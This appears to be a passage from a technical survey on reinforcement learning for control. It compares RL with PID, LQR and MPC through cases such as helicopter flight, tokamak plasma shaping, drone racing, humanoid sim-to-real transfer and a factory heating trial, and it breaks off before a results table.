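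Control engineers can often help an agent explore by describing useful starting positions or hopeless states. Someone who knows the machine can do this in an afternoon, and the computer still does the long search for a policy. This works less well when nobody knows what a good solution looks like, because the designer may steer the agent away from it. It also depends on a simulator that can restore a saved state, since nobody can put a real drone back in mid-air with the same speed and the same gust of wind.

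### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Pretraining on text lets language models solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins. Developers then reward them for correct answers in mathematics or for code that passes its tests. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches the models new solutions or makes them produce known ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

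The tests covered open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

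Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems in one benchmark, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked for the original model. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

The result fits how policy gradients work, because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, but the original model still performed better. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

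*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training finds solutions the original model doesn't produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula, which would match the experience with the 20-step chain.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so every solution is in some sense already available. They count a solution as within a model's reach if it appears within about a thousand attempts. Raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two would strictly be sharpening, but for anyone using the model it would be a new ability.

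## For which control tasks is reinforcement learning the better choice?

Exploration takes time and data, and many machines don't need it. Control engineers can often get a good feedback rule from a model of the machine or from a few hours of tuning. Three standard methods for this are PID control, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and model predictive control (MPC). Reinforcement learning is the better choice only where it outperforms them or saves enough work to justify the time and data it needs.

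### What the conventional methods need and guarantee

A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller works from the error e, the gap between a target and a measurement. It sets the action to

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Suppose a furnace needs about 2 kW to stay at its target temperature, and the proportional gain Kₚ is 0.5 kW per degree. With the proportional term alone, the furnace settles almost 4 degrees below the target, because the heater gives 2 kW only when the error is 4 degrees. The integral term keeps growing while the furnace is too cold, so it adds power until the furnace reaches the target.

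PID needs no model. Engineers can tune its three gains on the machine itself, but the formula doesn't guarantee stability, and gains that are too high make the machine oscillate. PID also handles only one measurement at a time, which is a problem when one adjustment affects several measurements. In a shower with separate hot and cold taps, for example, opening the hot tap to raise the temperature also raises the flow, so a loop that controls temperature disturbs the loop that controls flow.

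LQR handles many variables together, provided that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action:

s′ = As + Ba

The target is s = 0, and the aim is to minimise the sum of sᵀQs + aᵀRa over all future steps. The engineer chooses the matrices Q and R to set how heavily to penalise deviations and control effort. If A and B are known, solving one matrix equation (the Riccati equation) gives the best possible policy, the linear rule a = Ks.

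For example, a machine with one state variable might obey s′ = 1.1s + a, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. With Q = R = 1, the best policy is a = −0.70s, which shrinks the deviation to 40 per cent of its previous size at each step.

Vernade and colleagues explain why the best policy is also stable. The total future cost falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step, so it is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that never rises. Both results depend on the linear model being right. Most real machines are close to linear only near one operating point, and LQR does not account for limits such as a motor's maximum torque.

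MPC does take limits into account. At every step:

1. The controller measures or estimates the current state.
2. A solver uses the model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps, among those that respect the limits.
3. The machine carries out the first action only, and the process starts again.

Schoellig and colleagues describe versions of MPC that allow for errors in the model. If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can tighten the limits by a matching margin and prove that the real machine will stay within the original limits. Proofs of stability usually also require each plan to end in a region where a known controller can keep the machine.

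| Method | What the engineer supplies | What it guarantees | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | An error signal and three gains | Nothing by itself; if the loop is stable, the integral term removes lasting errors from a constant target | A few sums |
| LQR | A linear model and cost weights | Lowest cost and stability, if the model is right | One matrix multiplication |
| MPC | A model, a cost and limits | Stability and respect for the limits, under conditions on the model's error and the end of the plan | Solving an optimisation problem |
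| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward, and a simulator or machine to practise on | Nothing by itself | One pass through a network |

### When fitting a model first needs less data

LQR requires A and B, but an engineer who doesn't know them can estimate them from measurements and then solve the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. Benjamin Recht argued in a 2018 survey that learning methods should be tested on LQR with A and B unknown, because a method that performs badly on linear machines will probably also perform badly on complicated ones.

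The one-variable machine shows why fitting a model takes so little data. Its behaviour depends on two numbers, 1.1 and 1, and without noise two well-chosen steps are enough to determine both. Noise makes the estimates slightly wrong, but small errors have little effect on performance. An engineer who estimates 1.15 instead of 1.1 will use a gain of 0.75 instead of 0.70, which raises the true cost by less than half a per cent.

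A model-free method has to adjust the gain and compare the resulting costs. From a starting deviation of 1, gains of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give total costs of 1.81, 1.77 and 1.80. The costs differ by about 2 per cent, so random disturbances easily hide the differences, and the method needs many runs to find the best gain.

The gap tends to widen as machines get larger. At each step, a machine with 12 state variables gives 12 new measurements for fitting a model, whereas a model-free method learns from a single number, the cost. In 2018, Stephen Tu and Recht compared the two approaches mathematically for large amounts of data. They found that fitting a model took fewer samples to estimate the value of a fixed policy than a standard form of temporal-difference learning did, by a factor that can equal or exceed the number of state variables. They found a similar advantage over policy gradients on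 a family of simple control problems.

These results assume that the machine is linear. A linear model of a walking robot fails whenever a foot hits the ground, and more data doesn't fix a model of the wrong form.

### Helicopter flight

One of the earliest successes of reinforcement learning on a real aircraft also began by fitting a model. *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes a controller for a Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter 3.6 metres long that cost about $70,000. Even hovering is awkward, because the tail rotor that stops the body from spinning also pushes the helicopter sideways, so the helicopter has to lean slightly to stay in place.

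A human pilot first flew the helicopter while a computer recorded its state and the pilot's commands. The researchers fitted a nonlinear model to 339 seconds of this flight and checked it on another 140 seconds. They also built known physics into the model, such as the fact that a helicopter flies the same way whether it faces north or east.

They then searched for a policy in simulation. Their algorithm, PEGASUS, draws all the simulator's random numbers in advance and uses the same ones to test every policy. Each policy gets the same score every time it is tested, so a simple hill-climbing search can detect whether a small change has helped. When the researchers drew fresh random numbers for every test, the search failed to find any reasonable controller.

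The policy hovered the helicopter successfully on its first real flight, and held it steadier than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. After further training, the policy flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. The policy was a small network whose connections the researchers had chosen by hand, based on which control affects which motion. An earlier controller, designed with μ-synthesis, had flown this helicopter in simulation but not in reality. Ng and colleagues warned against concluding from this that μ-synthesis could not work.

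Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng later went on to flips, rolls and other aerobatics with a smaller helicopter. They learned the model and the desired path from a pilot's demonstrations, then calculated the controls with an extension of LQR to nonlinear machines. The harder flying thus relied more on conventional optimal control than the hovering had. (A later section covers tests of learned policies in a modified F-16 fighter.)

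### Shaping a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Physicists want to try many plasma shapes. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but they are vertically unstable, so any small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the magnetic coils correct it.

According to *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), engineers usually control a tokamak plasma by calculating a schedule of coil currents in advance and adding separate PID loops for the plasma's height, radial position and current. Another loop corrects the shape, which a program has to infer from magnetic measurements in real time. This usually works well, but adapting it to a new plasma shape takes substantial design effort.

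The researchers replaced all of this with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads 92 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. To get a new plasma shape, a designer writes a reward for matching it and trains a new policy in a simulator. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator.

In a test that moved the plasma through several basic shapes, the typical shape error was 0.75 cm, below the acceptable limit of 2 cm. The policies also held a plasma so tall that an uncorrected displacement would have nearly tripled in about 0.7 milliseconds. In another experiment, a policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

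Reinforcement learning mainly saved design effort. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, but only after a great deal of work. With reinforcement learning, some quantities stayed slightly off target throughout, the kind of lasting error that the integral term in a PID controller removes.

Later work applied the approach to a larger machine, DIII-D in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues trained policies with SAC in less than a day each, on 512 processor threads. The policies replaced both the shape calculation and the PID shape control. The best one usually kept the average deviation from the target shape below 1.2 cm. Each policy works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, which can change between experiments.

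The newest work, *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026), also addresses the shower-tap problem. It simulates a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France. The controller must manage the plasma's stored energy and its edge safety factor, a number that describes how the magnetic field lines wind round the plasma and helps to show whether it is stable. Raising the plasma current increases the energy and lowers the safety factor, while stretching the plasma raises both. Separate control loops would therefore interfere with each other, and retuning one would change how the other behaves. Instead, a single policy learned to coordinate the current, the stretching and the heating power. So far it has run only in simulation, and the results come from one training run.

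### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. They trained its control policy with PPO for 50 minutes in simulation, corrected the simulator with about 50 seconds of real flight data, and then trained the policy a little longer.

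| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. It had the advantage of sensing its own acceleration and reacting in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for an expert human. But the pilots' cameras had four times the frame rate, and the pilots could often recover after a crash.

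Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with an MPC controller that followed a precomputed path. With perfect position readings and simplified aerodynamics, MPC flew the fastest laps. With noisy readings or realistic aerodynamics, it couldn't finish a lap. Two simpler reinforcement learning policies failed in the same conditions, so Swift's success depended heavily on the corrections from real flights.

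The Swift races took place on the researchers' own indoor track. In April 2025 an outside body organised a contest in Abu Dhabi, where each drone had one forward camera and no external tracking. A team from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). Their drone beat three world champions in turn and reached about 100 km/h. It flew two laps in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the fastest human finish in the knockout heats took 19.14 seconds. None of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and neither drone recorded one in the final.

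The Delft policy is a network with three layers of 64 units. It commands the motors directly 500 times a second, whereas Swift used a PID loop to turn its commands into motor speeds. Only this network was trained with reinforcement learning. A separate system estimated the drone's position using image recognition and a Kalman filter.

The faster policy was less reliable. It won the time trial but completed only five of its seven flights, whereas the team's most reliable policy was several seconds slower and completed 88 per cent of 43 flights. Losing one drone in eight flights may be acceptable in a race, but not in a delivery service.

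Another entry in the contest used separate planning and control modules and reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The two teams also used different methods to locate their drones, so the gap in speed doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

*Race to Recovery* (2026), a study of driving at the limit of a car's grip, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting. Its evidence includes Swift and a policy with superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo. MPC has also had successes in racing and drifting, including controlled drifts in full-sized cars.

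### The same race under both approaches

Contests between teams can't show why one controller wins, because so much else differs. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, had three controllers fly the same seven-gate track and gave all three the same simplified model of the drone:

- Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours. MPC then tries to keep the drone where that flight says it should be at each moment.
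- Contouring control uses MPC to move as far as possible along a planned path while staying close to it. The path has no timetable.
- The reinforcement learning policy has no planned path. Its reward at each step is the distance it has gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. A crash costs 10 points and finishing earns 10.

In simulation, each controller flew from 50 random starting positions. The researchers then repeated the tests with a more realistic aerodynamic model and on a real drone. The table shows average lap times, with the success rate in brackets.

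| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic model | No finishes (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | No finishes (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

Trajectory tracking was fastest when the model was nearly right, but it used all the available thrust and had none left to correct a deviation. In earlier work, engineers made both MPC methods usable on the real track by flying more slowly. Trajectory tracking with reduced thrust took 6.12 seconds and succeeded every time, so it was slower than the reinforcement learning policy but more reliable. Contouring control took 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it.

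Song and colleagues then tested two explanations for the result. One was that reinforcement learning is simply a better optimiser, in which case it should also outperform MPC when given the same objective. They trained a policy to follow the precomputed trajectory using MPC's cost function, but it followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did. Both reached the best lap time of 4.9 seconds with the simplified model, and both did badly with the realistic one.

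Next, they kept the learning algorithm the same and changed the objective. One policy learned to follow the trajectory and another learned to make progress towards the gates. Neither was trained with varied drone parameters. With the realistic model, the trajectory policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the objective.

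Much of the problem comes from the trajectory's timetable. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second falls a tenth of a second behind, its target position is 2 metres ahead and may be round a corner. A controller that minimises the distance to that position will cut the corner and may hit the gate. Under the progress reward, a late drone loses a little time and carries on from where it is. The trained policy also kept further from the edges of the gates.

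The experiment is strong evidence about these particular controllers, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser. Standard MPC solvers need smooth and preferably convex cost functions, and Song and colleagues say that classic optimal control methods can't optimise the progress reward. Being able to use that objective is therefore an advantage of the learning algorithm. Some versions of MPC avoid this restriction by trying out many random action sequences in the model, but the study didn't include one.

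External cameras also gave all three controllers almost perfect data on the drone's position. They did the same for a policy that beat three human champions with a more powerful drone in June 2022, and the researchers say this helped it fly closer to the gates.

### Where simpler controllers do as well

Deep reinforcement learning can look more necessary than it is if researchers don't compare it with simple methods. In 2018 Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Recht tried a very simple search on the standard simulated walking and running robots, including the Half-Cheetah. Their policy was linear, so it multiplied the sensor readings by a table of weights to get the joint torques. In each round, the program did the following:

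1. It drew several random changes to the weights.
2. It ran the robot once with each change added and once with the change subtracted.
3. It moved the weights towards the versions that had earned more, by an amount that depended on the difference.

This search needed about as much simulated experience as the leading deep methods of the time, but at most a fifteenth of the computing used by the fastest of them. Results also varied widely with the random starting numbers, so the few runs researchers usually reported were a poor guide to a method's quality. The result shows that good scores on those benchmarks were weak evidence for deep networks and elaborate algorithms. It doesn't favour MPC or PID, because the search is still a form of trial and error. It also doesn't cover tasks such as walking over rubble with a camera, where a linear policy would have little chance.

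*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with the machine's existing PID controller. The policy controlled only the height of the plasma. In simulation, it was about as accurate as PID and used less coil effort. On the real machine, it controlled the plasma's height in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, which was comparable with PID, and it again used less coil effort.

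The saving in effort is useful but modest, given the work of building a detailed simulator and training a network. The researchers also found that adding an integral term, as in a PID controller, made the policy more robust to errors in the simulator. Xing and colleagues note that most tokamaks still usually use PID or a close variant for this job. Reinforcement learning may offer more for the plasma shapes in which EXL-50U's PID controller commonly leaves oscillations of about 5 cm.

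Most loops in a chemical plant are easier still. They hold one temperature, pressure or liquid level near a fixed value, and the machine responds simply to one valve or heater. If the controller's gains are hard to find by hand, Schoellig and colleagues point to Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the gains and uses it to choose which to try next. This method needs only a few trials on the real machine, and the result is still a PID, LQR or MPC controller that engineers know how to check.

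Conventional plasma control is also improving. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper as the first experimental demonstration of tokamak shape control by model predictive control (MPC). *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrated on MAST Upgrade in Britain that a shape controller can use neural networks without leaving all of the control to a learned policy.

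### What favours reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the physics is easier to simulate than to put into a form that a solver can use. Contact is the clearest example. The force on a robot's foot jumps from zero when the foot lands, and solvers that rely on smooth equations handle such jumps badly. Model predictive control (MPC) for walking robots therefore often fixes in advance when each foot will touch the ground. A learning algorithm only needs the simulator to return the next state, however complicated the calculation. Turbulent air is also easier to simulate than to put into a solver, although the simulation is usually only approximate. If nobody can simulate the physics even roughly, the policy has to be trained on the real machine.

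Long delays between actions and their effects can also favour reinforcement learning. An MPC controller that plans 20 steps of 50 milliseconds does not account for anything more than one second ahead unless the engineer adds an estimate of later performance. A learned value function supplies such an estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is why Swift took some turns better than the human pilots, who plan only about one gate ahead. Swift was slower than the pilots at the start and end of one difficult dive but faster over the whole manoeuvre.

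The simulator has to be fast as well as accurate. Swift needed 100 million simulated steps before its final adjustments. Choi and colleagues trained their policy for up to 4,000 episodes of 200 seconds, or more than nine days of continuous plasma, which no tokamak could provide for training.

The goal also has to be something a program can measure at nearly every step, such as distance to a gate or deviation from a target shape. Lap time alone would be too sparse a reward for an untrained agent. A goal such as "drive considerately" is much harder to express as a number, whether as a reward or as a cost function for MPC.

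A trained policy is also quick to run. On TCV, the controller had 50 microseconds for each decision. The Delft network needs roughly 10,000 multiplications per decision, few enough for the small processor that stabilises the drone. MPC has to solve a new optimisation problem every time, which may be too slow for a complicated machine. Engineers can also avoid this delay without reinforcement learning, by running MPC offline on many example states and training a network to copy its outputs. Schoellig and colleagues describe ways to keep the machine within its limits despite small copying errors.

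The choice also depends on how often the requirements change. If a plant manager lowers the maximum pressure in a vessel, an engineer can enter the new limit in an MPC controller, which will apply it in the next plan. If a reinforcement learning policy didn't receive the limit as an input during training, engineers have to retrain it in the simulator and repeat their tests on the new version.

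## What happens when a policy trained in simulation meets the real machine?

A policy trained in a simulator often does worse on the real machine because the simulator never behaves exactly like it. This difference is called the simulation gap. Developers of walking robots have found several ways to deal with it, but a recent trial on a factory heating network shows how much performance a policy can still lose.

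### Why robots learn to walk in a simulator

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, to walk in simulation. They ran 4,096 simulated copies at once and collected about 983 million time steps. At 125 time steps a second, a single real robot would have needed 91 days of continuous practice, and it would have fallen often early on.

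Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that many real systems have no simulator and that building one can be extremely difficult.

### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, survey the sources of the gap. The main ones for a walking robot are:

| Source | What simulators usually assume | What happens on the machine |
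|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid bodies touch at points, and friction follows a simple formula | Materials deform and friction varies with speed, so feet slip unexpectedly |
| Motors | Torque appears at once, in proportion to the command | Torque lags behind the command, and gears have some play |
| Sensors | Errors are random and always of similar size | Errors depend on motion, temperature and surfaces, and persist from one reading to the next |
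| Communication | Messages arrive instantly | Messages arrive late or get lost |
| Battery | The voltage is constant | Voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque |
| Wear and heat | The machine never changes | Joints loosen, and motors behave differently when hot |

Manufacturers also build filters and safety limits into the electronics that drive the motors, and they often don't let customers inspect them.

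Even a short delay can make a good policy useless. Without delay, the one-variable machine from the discussion of LQR, s′ = 1.1s + a, settles smoothly under its best policy, a = −0.70s. If each action takes effect one step late, the machine swings from side to side before it settles. If each action takes effect two steps late, the swings grow by about 5 per cent per step.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap between simulator and machine from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and on the machine. Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but developers don't need one, because an inaccurate simulator can still produce a good policy if its errors don't affect the task.

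### How a policy comes to rely on a simulator's errors

Training favours behaviour that earns a high return in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot whose motors are stronger than the real ones. The policy learns to jump, but the real robot can't get off the ground. Engineers can't detect this problem from the simulated return, because the jump works in the simulator.

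Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found a similar problem when they replaced the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts a two-legged robot's next state. They first trained the network on data from a single walking policy. It predicted that a second policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately in the physics simulator. The training data included too little about the states that the second policy reached.

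More varied data improved the policies that Dai and colleagues trained inside the network. Collecting 40,000 steps from 320 policies, rather than the same number from one, raised the trained policies' return from 0.15 to 0.90 on a normalised scale.

They also made several predictions at each step and penalised the policy where the predictions disagreed. On a slippery simulated floor, this raised the success rate from 77.6 to 93.6 per cent. A penalty ten times as large lowered it to 60.4 per cent, because it discouraged the policy from trying anything new. Prediction errors also build up over time, so success fell to 12.6 per cent when each practice run inside the network lasted 20 seconds instead of two.

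### Measuring the machine

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers do this in three steps:

1. They run the robot through a set of movements and record the commands and the resulting motion.
2. They replay the same commands in the simulator.
3. They adjust the simulator's masses, friction, delays and motor properties until the simulated motion matches the recording.

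In *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers compared how a small humanoid's real and simulated motors followed commands that jumped suddenly or varied as a sine wave, then tuned the simulator by hand. A policy trained in the tuned simulator worked on the real robot, with minor instability when the joints moved fast.

System identification can only adjust quantities that the simulator already includes. If the simulator treats a flexible joint as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will fully correct the error. System identification can also settle on a wrong value. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the floor's friction coefficient was 0.25, but the estimate was 0.89. A policy trained with that estimate failed throughout the test.

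### Training on many different machines

Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator is uncertain and trains one policy on many versions of it. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of physical parameters ξ from a distribution p(ξ). Training then maximises the average return over all these draws:

J(π) = E[return of π in simulator ξ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

If the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones, the policy should work on it without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

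In their standard training of TOCABI, Cha and colleagues varied floor friction and the mass of each body part between 60 and 140 per cent of their normal values, and motor strength between 80 and 120 per cent. They also delayed actions by up to 10 milliseconds, added sensor errors and pushed the robot at random.

Other teams choose quite different ranges. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) lists delays of up to 20 milliseconds but varies motor strength by only 5 per cent either way. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) describes varying joint properties by 50 per cent either way to avoid having to measure the motors first. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimum delay rises from two to five time steps during training, so the policy starts with an easier task.

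Policies trained this way now run on many real humanoids. Seo and colleagues, who trained walking policies in 15 minutes, also trained a Unitree G1 to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes. The robot company Figure reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it simulated years of walking in a few hours. It also reports that ten of its robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustments, but it gives no fall rates. A control loop below the network corrects the motors' torque about a thousand times a second.

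The first policy often doesn't work well enough on the real machine. According to *HuMBLE* (2026), a G1 robot's ankles were too stiff when its policy first ran on hardware, so the researchers added rough ground to the simulation. Seo and colleagues describe this as the normal cycle, in which developers train a policy, try it on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. Fast training matters because they may have to repeat the cycle many times.

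Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for physical effects missing from every simulated version. TOCABI walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor with all of Cha and colleagues' policies. When the researchers gave it heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, it fell with every policy trained using standard randomisation.

One method adds disturbances that ordinary simulation parameters can't produce. In half of the simulated copies of the robot, a small neural network with random weights adds up to 50 newton-metres of torque to each joint, depending on the robot's state. The weights change every episode. All the policies trained this way crossed the mat.

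### The price of randomisation

A policy that has to work on every simulated machine may be too cautious on the real one. Suppose a wheeled robot must be able to stop within one metre. It can do so from about 4 metres a second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only from about 2 metres a second on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, and it can't tell the floors apart. Its reward is its speed in metres a second, minus 10 if it fails to stop in time. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, it must stay at or below about 2 metres a second, even on the floor where it could safely go at 4.

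If half the simulated floors are slippery, driving at 4 metres a second earns a reward of 4 on the good floors and −6 on the slippery ones, an average of −1. Driving at 2 metres a second always earns 2. Training therefore produces a policy that drives at 2 metres a second even on good floors, where it could drive twice as fast.

The result also depends on how often each floor appears, so including a danger in the training range doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it. If only one simulated floor in ten is slippery, driving fast earns an average reward of 3, so the policy drives fast and crashes on every slippery floor.

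Cha and colleagues measured the effect of the range by testing policies in a second simulator, set to match TOCABI's normal properties. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres a second with their chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ranges and 0.35 with narrower ones. The narrow ranges probably did worst because even two simulators differ in ways that a policy has to tolerate.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that randomisation ranges usually have to be tuned manually, and that the real machine may still fall outside them. For tasks that need speed or precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

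### Inferring the conditions from recent history

The wheeled robot wouldn't have to be so cautious if it could test the floor. It could brake briefly, measure how quickly it slowed down, and then choose 4 metres a second on a good floor or 2 on a slippery one. With equal numbers of each, its average reward would rise from 2 to 3.

Rapid motor adaptation, introduced in *RMA* (2021), applies this idea to legged robots:

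1. In simulation, the program knows the true friction, load and other conditions. One network compresses them into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to walk with that list as an extra input.
2. A second network learns to estimate the list from the robot's recent states and actions.
3. The real robot uses only these estimates, because it has no direct measurement of the conditions.

The list only has to show how the robot should change its behaviour, not identify each physical quantity, so two conditions that need the same response can share the same numbers. The second network trains on walks guided by its own imperfect estimates, which prepares it for the states its mistakes lead to, much as DAgger does.

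This method still depends on the range of conditions simulated in training. If a robot has never practised with a heavy load, its recent history may not match anything from training.

### Learning a correction from real data

A learned correction can account for errors that have no corresponding setting in the simulator. Gao and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. They train a policy in simulation, run it on the real robot, and record the robot's actions and movements.
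2. They replay the actions in the simulator. A second policy learns to adjust each action so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
3. They build this correction into the simulator and continue training the original policy there.
4. They run the improved policy on the robot without the correction.

Suppose a real motor delivers only 80 per cent of the torque it should. When the policy commands 50 newton-metres in simulation, the correction subtracts 10, so the simulated motor is as weak as the real one. The policy learns to command 62.5 newton-metres to get 50. Leaving the correction on when the policy runs on the real motor would reduce the torque a second time. Gao and colleagues used the method for jumps and other agile movements on a G1, and report smaller tracking errors than with system identification or randomisation.

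Dai and colleagues go further. They adjust their learned model of the robot to about 30 minutes of data from the new conditions, then continue training the policy inside that model. They compared this with the other remedies on a simulated two-legged robot weighing 19 kilograms. The robot had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, while its speed command changed every ten seconds. The table shows the share of ten-second periods without a failure.

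| Method | With 15 kg load | On slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation kept the robot stable by crouching so deeply that it walked on its knees. The researchers wanted upright walking, so they counted this as a failure and scored it zero. It is an extreme case of the caution that randomisation can produce.

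On the real robot, the policy with narrow randomisation failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oiled plastic. Dai and colleagues ran only a few trials, and they report no hardware trials of the other remedies. To collect the data, they also had to run 20 different policies on the robot in conditions it couldn't yet handle. They name safer data collection as their next task.

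### A factory heating network

A company can sell many copies of the same walking robot, so one good simulator can serve them all, but an industrial plant is often one of a kind. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test site for industrial energy control.

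The policy controlled a gas boiler, two gas-fuelled units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store that it could charge or discharge. It had to keep the factory's water hot enough (70°C during production) while keeping costs low as electricity prices changed. The engineers trained it with PPO in a simulator. The policy made a decision every three minutes, and the plant's existing controllers continued to operate the pumps and valves.

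Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester had listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. With four more colleagues, they defined such obstacles mathematically and built a set of test tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), which became a journal article in 2021. Most of the nine arose at the factory in some form:

| Obstacle | At the factory |
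|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records | The engineers used a simulator instead |
| Few samples from the real system | They trained in the simulator and calibrated it with plant data |
| Many continuous states and actions | They gave each of the four devices three options, or 81 combinations |
| Safety limits | The old rule-based controller took over if the buffer tank became too hot or too cold |
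| Hidden states | Each store had only three temperature sensors, and the policy received no forecasts |
| Conflicting goals | The reward combined costs, temperature errors and switching in a weighted sum |
| Operators who want explanations | The policy ran the plant very differently from the old controller, which may reduce trust |
| Decisions in real time | Three minutes per decision left plenty of time |
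| Delays | Heat stored now may save money only hours later |

The simulator was hard to build, partly because manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's built-in controllers work. After calibration, its energy totals were within 6 per cent of the measured ones over two days. But several parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggested that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

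The policy beat the rule-based controller on most measures in simulation and lost to it on most measures at the plant:

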